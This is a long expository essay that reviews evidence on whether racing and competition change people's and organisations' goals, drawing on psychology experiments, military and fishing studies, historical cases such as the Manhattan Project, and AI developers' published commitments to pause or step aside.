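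In the other 19 designs, bad behaviour could not help anyone win. In one of them, participants moved sliders on a screen, and among the competitors the best of every 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity. Another design awarded symbolic medals for converting words into numbers, then let participants pay a small amount to increase or reduce the money of others in their group. If competitors were meaner in these second stages, it could not have been in order to win, so such designs come closer to measuring a change in what people want.

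If competition only led people to do whatever wins, the harm should be confined to the 26 designs in which misconduct helped. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those designs and the others, but they warn that the comparison had little power to detect one. The average effect could therefore be mostly racing strategy, mostly carry-over, or some of each.

### Carry-over from one game to the next

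Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, directly tested whether behaviour carries over from one setting to another. Participants spent less than 20 minutes in a setting that rewarded either cooperation or defection, then made one-off anonymous choices where those rewards no longer applied.

Both settings used the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the safety game between the two laboratories. In the cooperative setting, two cooperators earned 4 each per round and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the other earned nothing. After each round, the same pair had a 7/8 chance of playing again, so a pairing lasted eight rounds on average. Two people who kept cooperating could expect 32 each. Someone who always defected, and whose partner defected from the second round on, could expect 12, made up of 5 in the first round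 and 1 in each of seven more rounds on average.

In the harsh setting, a lone defector earned 6, and the chance of another round was only 1/8. Steady cooperation was worth about 4.6 and immediate defection about 6.1, so cooperation could not last. Participants learned which choice earned more, and cooperation was common in the first setting and rare in the harsh one.

The clearest test was a dictator game played afterwards, in which each participant divided 100 units of money between themselves and another person, who could do nothing in return. People from the cooperative setting gave away 22.7%, compared with 9.5% for people from the harsh setting. Peysakhovich and Rand had given the harsh-setting group a larger sum at the start to make up for its lower earnings, so that group was not poorer.

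This first experiment had only 96 participants, in six sessions, but an online version with 237 people produced a similar gap, 27.4% against 16.5%. The recipients in the online version had not played in the earlier games, so participants were not repaying a group that had treated them well or badly. In a further experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting were also more willing to pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. The effect therefore went beyond repeating the same choice, and Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that the settings had probably changed people's preferences, at least for a while.

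Some of the change was in what people expected of others. In a game where one player could entrust money to another, people from the harsh setting expected to get back 33 units out of 150, and those from the cooperative setting expected 48. Such expectations can't explain the results of the dictator game, because the recipient makes no decision.

Habit is a more likely explanation for the carry-over. After the games, participants answered three short puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, such as how old Adam is if he and Mark are 28 in total and Mark is 20 years older. (He is 4, but many people say 8.) The carry-over appeared among those who got at least one puzzle wrong, while the 31 people who got them all right showed no clear effect. A habit that people drop when they stop to think would produce this pattern, but 31 people are too few to show that careful thinkers are unaffected.

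This is only partly reassuring for the race-then-stop plan. According to Peysakhovich and Rand's theory, people who think carefully about an anonymous one-off game realise that keeping the money pays best, whichever setting they came from. If so, reflection would remove a habit learned in a race without making the winner generous. A winner who stopped to think would behave humanely again only if they still had humane goals.

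The experiment also had no neutral group, so the harsh setting may have made people meaner, or the cooperative one may have made them kinder. Peysakhovich and Rand expect that Americans without such training would behave like the cooperative group, which would mean that the harsh setting caused most of the difference, but they did not test this. The experiment was not a race either, because nobody won anything by finishing ahead. Defectors in the harsh setting were exploiting strangers in brief encounters.

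Peysakhovich and Rand cite an experiment that is closer to a race. Herz and Taubinsky (2013) found that experience in highly competitive markets made people care much less about fairness when they later divided money, and that this effect persisted. Peysakhovich and Rand also cite experiments in which earlier rules had little effect on later trust or sharing, or an effect that soon faded.

In two more of the cited studies, the rules changed partway through from ones that could sustain cooperation to ones that could not. Cooperation started somewhat higher than the new rules justified and then quickly collapsed. This quick response to new incentives doesn't show that a winner would adapt just as fast, because the participants were giving up cooperation after it had stopped benefiting them. The race-then-stop plan requires people to give up ruthlessness, even if it still benefits them.

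### Cheating after a win

Schurr and Ritov (2016), in *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior*, studied how people behave after a contest. Participants competed in pairs on a test of perception, then played a game of chance against someone else. Each player rolled two dice under a cup, looked at them through a hole in the bottom, and took as many shekels as the dice showed from a packet of twelve, leaving the rest for another participant. Nobody could check the roll, but honest players would have claimed 7 on average. Winners of the first contest claimed almost 9 and losers about 6.5, according to Schurr's account in Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *The Science Behind Dishonesty*.

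Schurr and Ritov found the effect only when people had won by outperforming others, not when they had been lucky or had met a personal goal. They suggested that beating someone makes people feel entitled to more. The finding would count against the race-then-stop plan, since the winners took more than their share even though they had nothing left to win from their first opponents. It would also fit Yudkowsky's suggestion that victory activates a tendency in winners while losers keep their ideals, although the prize was a pair of earbuds, which gave the winners little experience of power.

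But the effect did not appear in a larger test. Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, point out that only 23 people rolled the dice in the main study. Schurr and Ritov compared them with people who had rolled dice without competing first, but those people came from a separate study, so participants had not been randomly assigned to compete or not. Without a proper comparison group, a gap between winners and losers might mean that losing makes people more honest.

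Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 259 students, randomly assigning them to win, lose or do the perception test alone. They fixed the results by pairing each competitor with one of two trained helpers, who scored either zero or full marks. The dice now paid 25p per spot, so honest players would have taken 175p on average.

| Group | Average amount taken |
|---|---|
| Winners | 213p |
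| Losers | 204p |
| No competition | 203p |

All three groups cheated, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The original gap of about 2.5 points would have been worth about 62p at 25p per spot. The gap here was 9p, and the results are hard to reconcile with a true gap much above 30p.

In a second experiment, 275 students taking part online tossed a coin ten times, and some were paid for the heads they reported. Winners and losers both claimed about 5.7 heads on average. People who had not competed claimed 5.3 if their cheating lost nobody else money and 5.9 if it did, but these differences could again easily be chance. Winners also did not feel more entitled than the others.

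Colman and colleagues mention that Schurr and Ritov's participants knew the leftover money would go to people who had not played the dice game. This difference might matter, because winners may have felt freer to take money from those people. If so, the effect is real but limited to situations like that one. The replication also can't exclude a small effect, because it had about 85 people in each group and detecting an effect as small as Huber and colleagues' average would take about 2,200.

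### Small lies and larger ones

*Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* summarises an experiment by Garrett and colleagues (2016) on how dishonesty escalates. People in a brain scanner repeatedly estimated how much money was in pictures of jars of pennies. Payments sometimes rewarded inaccurate estimates, which could benefit or harm the participant or an associate.

Participants became more dishonest as the trials went on when dishonesty benefited them. Activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, fell over the same trials, and a larger fall from one trial to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the trial after that. The participants may have got used to lying, so that it bothered them less. That would be the loss of reluctance that Bernard Williams feared in politicians.

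Participants may also have learned that nobody objected, in which case their beliefs about the risk had changed. The incentive to lie was still present while the lies were growing, so the escalation is not carry-over. To find out whether it lasts, researchers would have to remove the incentive and see whether the estimates became accurate again. The experiment involved no contest between participants, and it used a single task, which is a weak basis for general conclusions given how much results varied across Huber and colleagues' designs.

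### Norms that belong to a job

People may also be ruthless at work and decent at home. If so, a race could make ruthlessness the norm in a role without changing the values of the people who fill it.

In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal ran an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. A randomly chosen half answered questions about their work, and the other half about their leisure. All then tossed a coin ten times in private and could earn up to $200 by reporting winning tosses. They were paid only if they reported at least as many wins as another participant, so the task was competitive.

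Vranka and Houdek (2015) report in *Many faces of bankers' identity* that bankers who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their coin tosses, and those who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2%. If nobody reported a win as a loss, the leisure group lied about roughly 3% of its losing tosses and the work group about 16%. The researchers who ran the experiment describe the leisure group as honest on average in a summary published by the University of Zurich. They got similar results from 80 employees of other banks, but questions about work did not make 133 people in other industries less honest.

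Because a lottery decided who answered which questions, the two groups of bankers should have had the same values on average. If years in banking had made them dishonest in general, the group asked about leisure should have cheated too. The simplest explanation is that the questions about work activated norms that the bankers associated with their jobs. Vranka and Houdek dispute the conclusion that banking culture weakens honesty, because questions about a job in a bank might also make people think about money or about what the public expects of bankers.

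If racing norms are tied to a role in this way, a winner could in principle drop them, but winning does not take anyone out of the role. Alder's director would return the next morning to the same office and staff, which would all be reminders of how the laboratory behaves when it races. Giving the winnings to a new organisation with its own customs might then do more good than the director's sincere wish to stop.

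The evidence for such a switch is now weaker than it was in 2014. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the same task with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Both samples showed some dishonesty, but questions about work did not significantly increase it. In the larger sample, the questions raised reported wins by about 0.1 per ten tosses, compared with about 0.7 in the original study.

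Rahwan and colleagues also looked for signs that competitiveness explained the result. When they combined their data with the original bank's, thinking about work did not make bankers rate being the best as more important, and bankers who rated it highly did not report more wins. So even if the original result was correct for that bank, there is little reason to attribute it to competition rather than another part of the job.

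The replication also has a serious weakness. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many of the institutions worried about what the results would show, and the researchers expect that only banks with a sound culture volunteered. The check on whether the questions had brought banking to mind also failed in the Middle East. Participants there completed words such as "_ _ock", and only two of the 71 who had been asked about work wrote "stock", while 47 wrote "clock". The original finding may have been a fluke, or it may be true of banks that no longer take part in such studies.

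### From minutes to years

People in a laboratory know when the contest is over, which real winners seldom do. But the stakes are low, and someone who has claimed an extra 25p has far less to justify than a director who cut a safety review. Short experiments are therefore better at detecting new habits and beliefs than at detecting self-justification, and they give people little time to grow attached to winning. They also randomly assign people to compete, whereas most real racers chose to enter. Changes in personality over years have to be studied in people who spend those years in competitive or military work.

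How much a small effect matters over a long race depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose each day of racing makes someone's conduct worse by 0.085 standard deviations, the average effect Huber and colleagues found, and half of the accumulated change disappears overnight. The total levels off at 0.17, which would be hard to notice. If only 5% disappears each night, it levels off at 1.7, and someone who started out average ends up behaving worse than about 95% of people did at the start. Peysakhovich and Rand did not measure how carry-over grows with longer exposure or how long it lasts, and they call for experiments on both.

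## Long-run studies of people in military and competitive work

A soldier may spend years in work that rewards toughness, far longer than any laboratory contest lasts. If soldiers are less kind than civilians, it could be because kind people are less likely to join (self-selection), because kind recruits are more likely to drop out (filtering), or because the work changes those who stay (reshaping). Self-selection resembles filtering because it changes who is in the occupation without changing any individual.

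Researchers can tell whether the work changes people or filters them by testing the same people before, during and after it. In *Personality Change During Military Basic Training*, Vickers, Hervig and colleagues studied two samples of US Navy recruits. In one, 131 men filled in a questionnaire after about a week of training, and 86 other men filled it in about six weeks later. The later group scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. Filtering could explain this, since anxious recruits might have left before the later test. But in the other sample, the same 40 recruits answered both times, none dropped out, and their neuroticism still fell by 0.24 standard deviations.

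Following people over time can't alone show that their work changed them, because young adults change anyway. Vickers and colleagues had no civilians for comparison, so they argued that the changes they saw were too fast to be normal maturation. Neuroticism falls by about 0.62 standard deviations between student age and adulthood, or only about 0.01 every two months. A change in candour is harder to rule out. An older study of recruits, which Vickers and colleagues describe, found slightly more callous answers late in training, but the recruits may only have become more willing to admit to callousness.

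### German conscripts and their civilian peers

Until 2011 Germany required most young men to serve in the armed forces, but those who objected to bearing arms could apply for civilian service instead. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012) compared men who chose the military, where service took nine months, with men who chose civilian service. They tested the men's personalities at school and three more times over six years.

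The main result concerns agreeableness, one of five broad personality traits that psychologists measure with questionnaires. High scorers are considerate, trusting and helpful, while low scorers are more cynical and more inclined to compete than cooperate. Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, report that the future soldiers in Jackson's study already scored 0.29 standard deviations lower than the men who chose civilian service. If scores follow a bell curve, a future soldier picked at random would be less agreeable than a random man from the civilian group about 58% of the time.

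To estimate the effect of military service, Jackson and colleagues compared 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had had similar personalities at school. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that agreeableness then rose by 0.32 standard deviations among the civilians and 0.21 among the soldiers. The title of Washington University in St. Louis' *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable* misleadingly suggests that the soldiers' agreeableness fell, although its text describes the change correctly.

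Service therefore made a difference of about 0.11, compared with 0.29 for self-selection, so service accounts for a little over a quarter of the combined gap of about 0.40. This sum is rough because Jackson and colleagues estimated the effect of service in a matched group and the initial gap in a wider one.

The soldiers' lower agreeableness persisted five years after training, when the men were at university or in work. They were no longer under a sergeant's orders, so this looks like carry-over from the training. However, Fradera describes a smaller group, measured four times, in which the civilians kept becoming more agreeable while the soldiers barely changed. The gap apparently kept growing after the soldiers had left the army. If training alone had caused it, it would more likely have stopped growing when the training ended.

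The soldiers may have later taken harsher jobs or made different friends. They may also have been developing more slowly from the start, since men with matching scores at school can still differ in how fast those scores were rising. The comparison also can't show whether military service slowed the soldiers' development or civilian service made the others kinder.

### Later studies of recruits

Schult and Sparfeldt repeated the comparison with 129 men from a national survey, who came from all types of school and all parts of Germany. The soldiers again started out less agreeable, by 0.33 standard deviations. But between 2005 and 2009 their average rose from 5.08 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, while the civilians' average fell from 5.38 to 5.20. The initial gap almost disappeared, the opposite of what Jackson and colleagues found. This reversal could be chance, because the sample was small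 and the survey asked only three questions per trait. The study is also a working paper without external review. It supports the finding that men who join the military are less agreeable to begin with, but not the finding about how they change afterwards.

*Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, by Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, is the largest of these studies and followed 1,191 Swiss soldiers and 441 civilians for about a year. It found that 18 weeks of basic training made soldiers more outgoing, conscientious, emotionally stable and self-confident, relative to civilians. The paper lists no effect on agreeableness. The soldiers' gains did not fade detectably after training, but participation fell from 1,632 to as few as 288, so the study could have missed a moderate change. The US Navy study also found no clear change in agreeableness.

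*What do you bring to the table* (2023) compared recruits who passed basic training with those who did not. Those who passed scored higher on psychoticism, which, despite its name, mostly reflects tough-mindedness, hostility and impulsiveness. Among 132 infantry recruits who passed at the first attempt, extraversion rose and neuroticism fell over 26 weeks, but psychoticism did not clearly change. This training therefore seems to have filtered for psychoticism more than it increased it.

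Military training differs from a race because instructors deliberately try to change recruits. Jackson describes them as working all day to break down recruits' individuality and replace it. If nine months of this training slows the growth of agreeableness by only about 0.11 standard deviations, ordinary competition may do less in the same time. But a race between laboratories could last much longer, and its leaders would have far more power than a conscript.

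### When a lottery chooses the soldiers

Argentina chose its conscripts by public lottery, which removes self-selection. Each year the lottery assigned a number to every combination of the last three digits of men's identity cards, and the government called up healthy men with numbers above a cut-off. For *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,133 men in 2018, 24 to 42 years after they turned 18. A high number raised a man's chance of serving by almost 40 percentage points, and the researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of service.

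The effect on opinions was large. By these estimates, service raised the share of men who would accept a coup against an elected government from about 7% to 25%, support for the right to bear arms from 16% to 31%, and support for compulsory military service from 44% to 61%. Personality changed less, with tolerance scores falling by about 7% and belligerence rising by about 10%.

Only 6% of the invited men took part. But the proportion with high numbers was almost the same in the sample as in the population, so the lottery result doesn't seem to have affected who replied. Ertola Navajas and colleagues also checked men born in 1976, who went through the lottery but never served because the government abolished conscription. Those with high numbers did not clearly differ from those with low numbers, which suggests that service, and not the draw, caused the changes.

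Because the lottery removes self-selection, this is the best evidence that a harsh occupation can have effects that last for decades. It provides little evidence about whether the effects accumulate. Navy conscripts served up to two years, twice the army minimum, yet the effect on them was not clearly different. If hardening built up steadily, they should have changed more, though the survey may have been too small to detect a difference.

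Conscription may also have changed how the men behaved later. Using the same lottery, Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky (2009) found in *Conscription and Crime* that conscription made men more likely to have a criminal record. A year out of civilian work could have contributed to this even if the men's goals stayed the same.

### Fishing alone or in teams

Soldiers learn discipline and obedience, but they do not usually compete with each other for a living. In *Rise and fall of competitiveness in individualistic and collectivistic societies*, Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) compared fishermen who do with fishermen who work in teams. The first group fish alone in small boats on a lake in north-eastern Brazil and compete for the best spots, prices and trading partners. The second group fish at sea, about 50 kilometres away, where the nets are too heavy for one man. The two groups have similar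 schooling and incomes.

Each of 289 fishermen threw a tennis ball ten times at a bucket three metres away. Before throwing, he chose between one unit of money for every hit and a contest against an unknown opponent. The contest paid three units per hit if he won, one if he tied and nothing if he lost. His choice could not affect the opponent's pay, so a man who disliked taking money from others had no reason to avoid the contest.

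At the lake, 45.6% of fishermen chose to compete, compared with 27.6% at the sea. The difference was small among newer fishermen and large among experienced ones. The table gives the shares Leibbrandt and colleagues report for men with at least 20 years of experience, and the shares for everyone else, calculated from their totals.

| Years of fishing | Chose to compete at the lake | Chose to compete at the sea |
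|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 41% | 33% |
| 20 or more | 54% | 21% |

The gap in willingness to compete between lake and sea fishermen is about 7 percentage points among the less experienced and 33 among the more experienced. Nearly half of the increase arises because experienced sea fishermen are less willing to compete than inexperienced ones. Teamwork or age might explain this decline. Buser, Cappelen and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 66,000 people in 62 countries for *A competitive world* and found that younger people are more willing to compete. If willingness normally falls with age, the decline among sea fishermen is ordinary, and solitary fishing has an even larger effect than the 14-point rise among lake fishermen suggests.

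Leibbrandt and colleagues compared fishermen with different amounts of experience at a single point in time, rather than following the same men over time, so they had to argue separately that the difference in competitiveness did not come from who joined or left. They found nobody who had moved between the lake and the sea. Men who had moved to the lake from elsewhere were about as competitive as the other lake fishermen (43.9% and 46%). Throwing skill and willingness to take risks did not vary with experience.

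They also looked for general differences between the communities. In both places, about 15% of women who did not fish chose to compete, as did about 36% of fishermen when they could enter a contest as part of a pair. The change at the lake was therefore quite specific to competing alone.

Departures from the lake give a direct but rough estimate of filtering. Of the men who left or stopped fishing, 39.5% had chosen to compete, compared with 46.2% of those who stayed. These percentages imply that 38 of the 170 men left or stopped fishing, which raised the share who had chosen to compete from 44.7% to 46.2%. Filtering therefore added 1.5 percentage points, while the difference between less and more experienced lake fishermen was about 14. At that rate, it would take about nine such rounds of departures to produce the whole difference, and only a tenth of the original men would remain.

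Leibbrandt and colleagues conclude that migration cannot explain their results, but 38 departures are too few to rule it out. The true gap between those who left and those who stayed could plausibly be more than 20 points. In that case, three rounds of departures might be enough to explain the results, even with nearly half of the men still fishing. Reshaping remains the more likely explanation, especially since filtering at the lake could not explain the fall at the sea. Only a study that tested new fishermen and retested them twenty years later could properly measure both reshaping and filtering.

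### From scores to goals

Neither a personality score nor a choice about a bucket game measures a terminal goal. In agreeableness questionnaires, people report how they usually behave and feel, which depends on habits and expectations as well as on what they want.

The lake fishermen may simply have learned that competing pays. Those who chose the ball-throwing contest earned about 300 reais a month from fishing, compared with 213 for those who did not. There was no comparable difference among the sea fishermen. A man who has done well by competing may expect to win this contest too, and enter for the money. Researchers would need to find him choosing contests he expected to lose money on to show that he had come to value winning itself.

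The Argentine results are similarly ambiguous. A former conscript who accepts coups may value order more than he used to, or he may have adopted the army's beliefs about what civilian governments do. Support for compulsory service could partly be self-justification, since a man who gave up a year of his life has a reason to think it was worthwhile.

The scores still provide some evidence about goals. Someone who stops caring about other people for their own sake will probably become less considerate in daily life, and a questionnaire should pick up part of that. The small and inconsistent changes in agreeableness therefore count against the idea that harsh work quickly destroys most people's concern for others. Where scores stay lower for years after people leave, a temporary racing strategy is unlikely to be the reason, though habit, belief or self-justification could be.

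Averages can hide large changes in a few people. A difference of 0.11 standard deviations would appear if every soldier changed by that amount, or if one in twenty changed by 2.2 and the rest did not change. The second possibility would matter much more in a race, because filtering could then put those few in charge. Researchers cannot tell which happened from any of these averages. They would need to report how much each person changed, allowing for the error in individual scores, and then see who rose to the top.

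## Organisations that raced and had to decide whether to stop

Filtering can put a few unusually ruthless people in charge of an organisation, but its working goals, the aims its decisions actually serve, can also shift without anyone in it changing. Those goals depend on who works there, who decides and who provides the money, and competition can affect all three.

Suppose Alder begins with 100 staff, 80 of whom would restore the six-month safety review even if the laboratory lost its lead as a result. The staff doubles every year, nobody leaves, and half the recruits would also restore the review. After three years, 430 of the 800 staff would restore it, or 54%, down from 80%. Suppose also that Alder promotes people who deliver on time, so that cautious employees are half as likely as others to be promoted at each of the three steps to senior management. Cautious people then hold about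 13% of the senior posts. Alder's working goals have changed, although no individual's have. At the level of laboratories, this counts as reshaping, but the cause is a change in who works at Alder and who runs it.

Departures can speed this up, because the people who object most to a shorter review have the strongest reason to resign over it. Taking investors' money also creates obligations to them. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, described a cap on what the company's shareholders could earn. (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) The cap was meant to remove the incentive to chase unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophic. OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025. Such a change alters what managers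 owe investors, regardless of what the managers themselves want.

Sociologists use the term "goal displacement" for an organisation starting to treat its means as its end. Robert Michels described an example in *Political Parties* (1911), a study of European socialist parties, chiefly Germany's. To win elections, the parties built large organisations with paid officials, newspapers and funds. The officials then depended on the party for their living and avoided anything that might lead the government to suppress it. In August 1914, after years of campaigning against war, the German party's deputies voted to fund the war. Michels attributed the vote to the wish to preserve the organisation. But many deputies believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, and this new belief could also explain the vote.

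Robert Merton described a different process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Organisations train officials to follow rules strictly because this makes their work reliable, and the officials come to value the rules for their own sake, even when following a rule defeats its purpose. Merton's officials acquire a new goal, much like Mill's miser, whereas Michels's officials may still want only a secure job, and the party changes because it has come to depend on them.

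### The charity that helped to defeat polio

Some organisations achieve their aim and then have to decide what to do next. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. By 1954, according to PBS's *Polio crusade*, it was collecting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although tuberculosis, cancer and heart disease were greater threats. The foundation, now called the March of Dimes, says it spent its first 17 years searching for a vaccine. In 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked.

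The sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in *The Volunteers* (1957), when polio was already declining. *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, an article in e-Volunteerism, says the foundation had to ask what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills used the term "succession of goals" for the replacement of an achieved aim by a new one. The year after his book appeared, the foundation dropped polio from its name and took up birth defects and arthritis. *Show Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work*, a report in a Utah newspaper, describes local leaders watching the foundation's president present the new objectives by closed-circuit television, including one county chairman who found the wider purposes exciting.

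The foundation's decision not to disband after it had won is weak evidence of goal displacement. Volunteers who had joined to protect children from disease could pursue the same final goal by fighting birth defects, and dismantling a network that could raise so much money would have been wasteful. Staff who only wanted to keep their jobs would have made the same decision. To tell these motives apart, a researcher would need to know whether the foundation preferred new causes where it could do the most good or those that would attract the most donations.

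### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the project from Liverpool. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled that he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He did not intend anyone to use it, even against Germany. His reason for racing would end once Germany could no longer build a bomb, so his plan had an unusually clear stopping point.

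Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb weakened long before he left. In a recollection printed in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he could see from the beginning that the German threat did not really justify his presence. He kept working, very unhappily, because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Then in March 1944, according to The Independent, he heard an American general remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Towards the end of that year he learned that Germany had given up its project long before, so he resigned and left before Christmas. His reluctance may have helped him notice that his reason had gone, as we would expect from Williams's argument.

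*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement against nuclear weapons, describes Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying, the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and his belongings vanished on the journey home. Nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

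Rotblat also reported why colleagues said they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work as the calculations predicted. Others argued that the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

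The argument about Japan gave people a new reason to continue the work without requiring a new goal. Someone who had wanted to end the war with as few Allied deaths as possible could still want that in the fight against Japan. The argument may also have been partly self-justification, since it let people finish what they had spent years building.

The scientists who feared for their careers stayed out of momentum. They had not come to want a bomb, but by 1944 leaving would have done them more harm than carrying on. How Rotblat was treated when he left suggests that their fears were reasonable. The scientists who let others decide had never made their work conditional on the German threat, so its end gave them no reason to reconsider.

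Curiosity is the best candidate for a changed goal. People who had begun the research to stop Hitler now wanted to see the result for its own sake. But physicists are usually curious about physics before they work on weapons. The war may have given them a respectable reason to do work that already fascinated them, and they remained fascinated after that reason lapsed. Their curiosity would show that the race had changed their goals only if it had grown during the project, and Rotblat's account does not establish that it did.

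He was also writing forty years later, as the person who had left, and his colleagues may have given him the reasons that sounded best. Some of them may not have known what he knew about Germany, especially since he could not tell them. That could explain why they stayed through the winter, but not why they stayed after Germany surrendered.

According to Rotblat, many of the scientists driven by curiosity thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test, and those who hoped to shorten the war were ready to wait until peace. They had a reasonable case for each delay. Many of them did then act. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* reports that the government ignored a petition from the physicist Leo Szilard, and that after the bombings many scientists formed groups to prevent a repeat. These groups later merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which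 campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. The race had apparently not destroyed these scientists' humane goals, but by the time they acted on them, the government had the bomb and no longer needed their consent.

The project as a whole may never have had the goal that Rotblat attributed to it. If he reported the general's remark correctly, at least one leader was looking beyond Germany while the German threat still seemed real to the scientists. In that case, the scientists and their employer had followed the same racing strategy for different reasons, and when the scientists' reason no longer applied in late 1944, the leadership could continue without changing its goals.

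### Written promises to stop

Scientists at Los Alamos had no agreed condition for ending their work, but some AI developers have published one. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race late in AGI's development that left no time for safety precautions.

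This clause applies when the racer is losing, whereas most race-then-stop plans apply after it has won. A racer who wants everyone to benefit from AGI should be willing to let a careful rival build it, just as a director who wants cures should welcome Birch's offer of one. Keeping the promise would therefore be strong evidence of humane goals. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would itself decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, so a laboratory that had come to want the lead for its own sake could always decide that no rival qualified.

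The clause's status is unclear. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of principles by its chief executive that does not include the clause. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but does not explain why he left out the clause. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival, but the Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June.

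Altman has voiced a version of the worry that racing changes the people doing it. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology so widely that nobody controls it. That would limit what a corrupted winner could do, but unlike the Charter's clause, it doesn't require any developer to stop racing.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a broader promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic kept the promise through several revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public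 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. But a footnote said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had reported that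 protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept the commitment by defining the future safeguards in ways that were easy to satisfy, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

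In its policy, Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations. Both depend on rivals and concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive price or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
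| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first row is close to a written race-then-stop plan, but Anthropic's lead would shrink while it waited. If Anthropic is five months ahead, counts only a lead of more than two months as significant, and its rivals keep going, the commitment lapses after three months, whether or not Anthropic has solved the safety problem. One careless competitor close behind would remove the obligation to delay in both of the first two rows, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every competitor would be careful. The promises are therefore weakest in the race that people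 fear most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, which is again the observability problem.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to this reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting any laboratory's safety promises. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. The damage could extend beyond Anthropic's reputation, because promises to stop are most useful when rivals believe them. But Anthropic would have misled those rivals even more by leaving the promise in place while expecting to break it.

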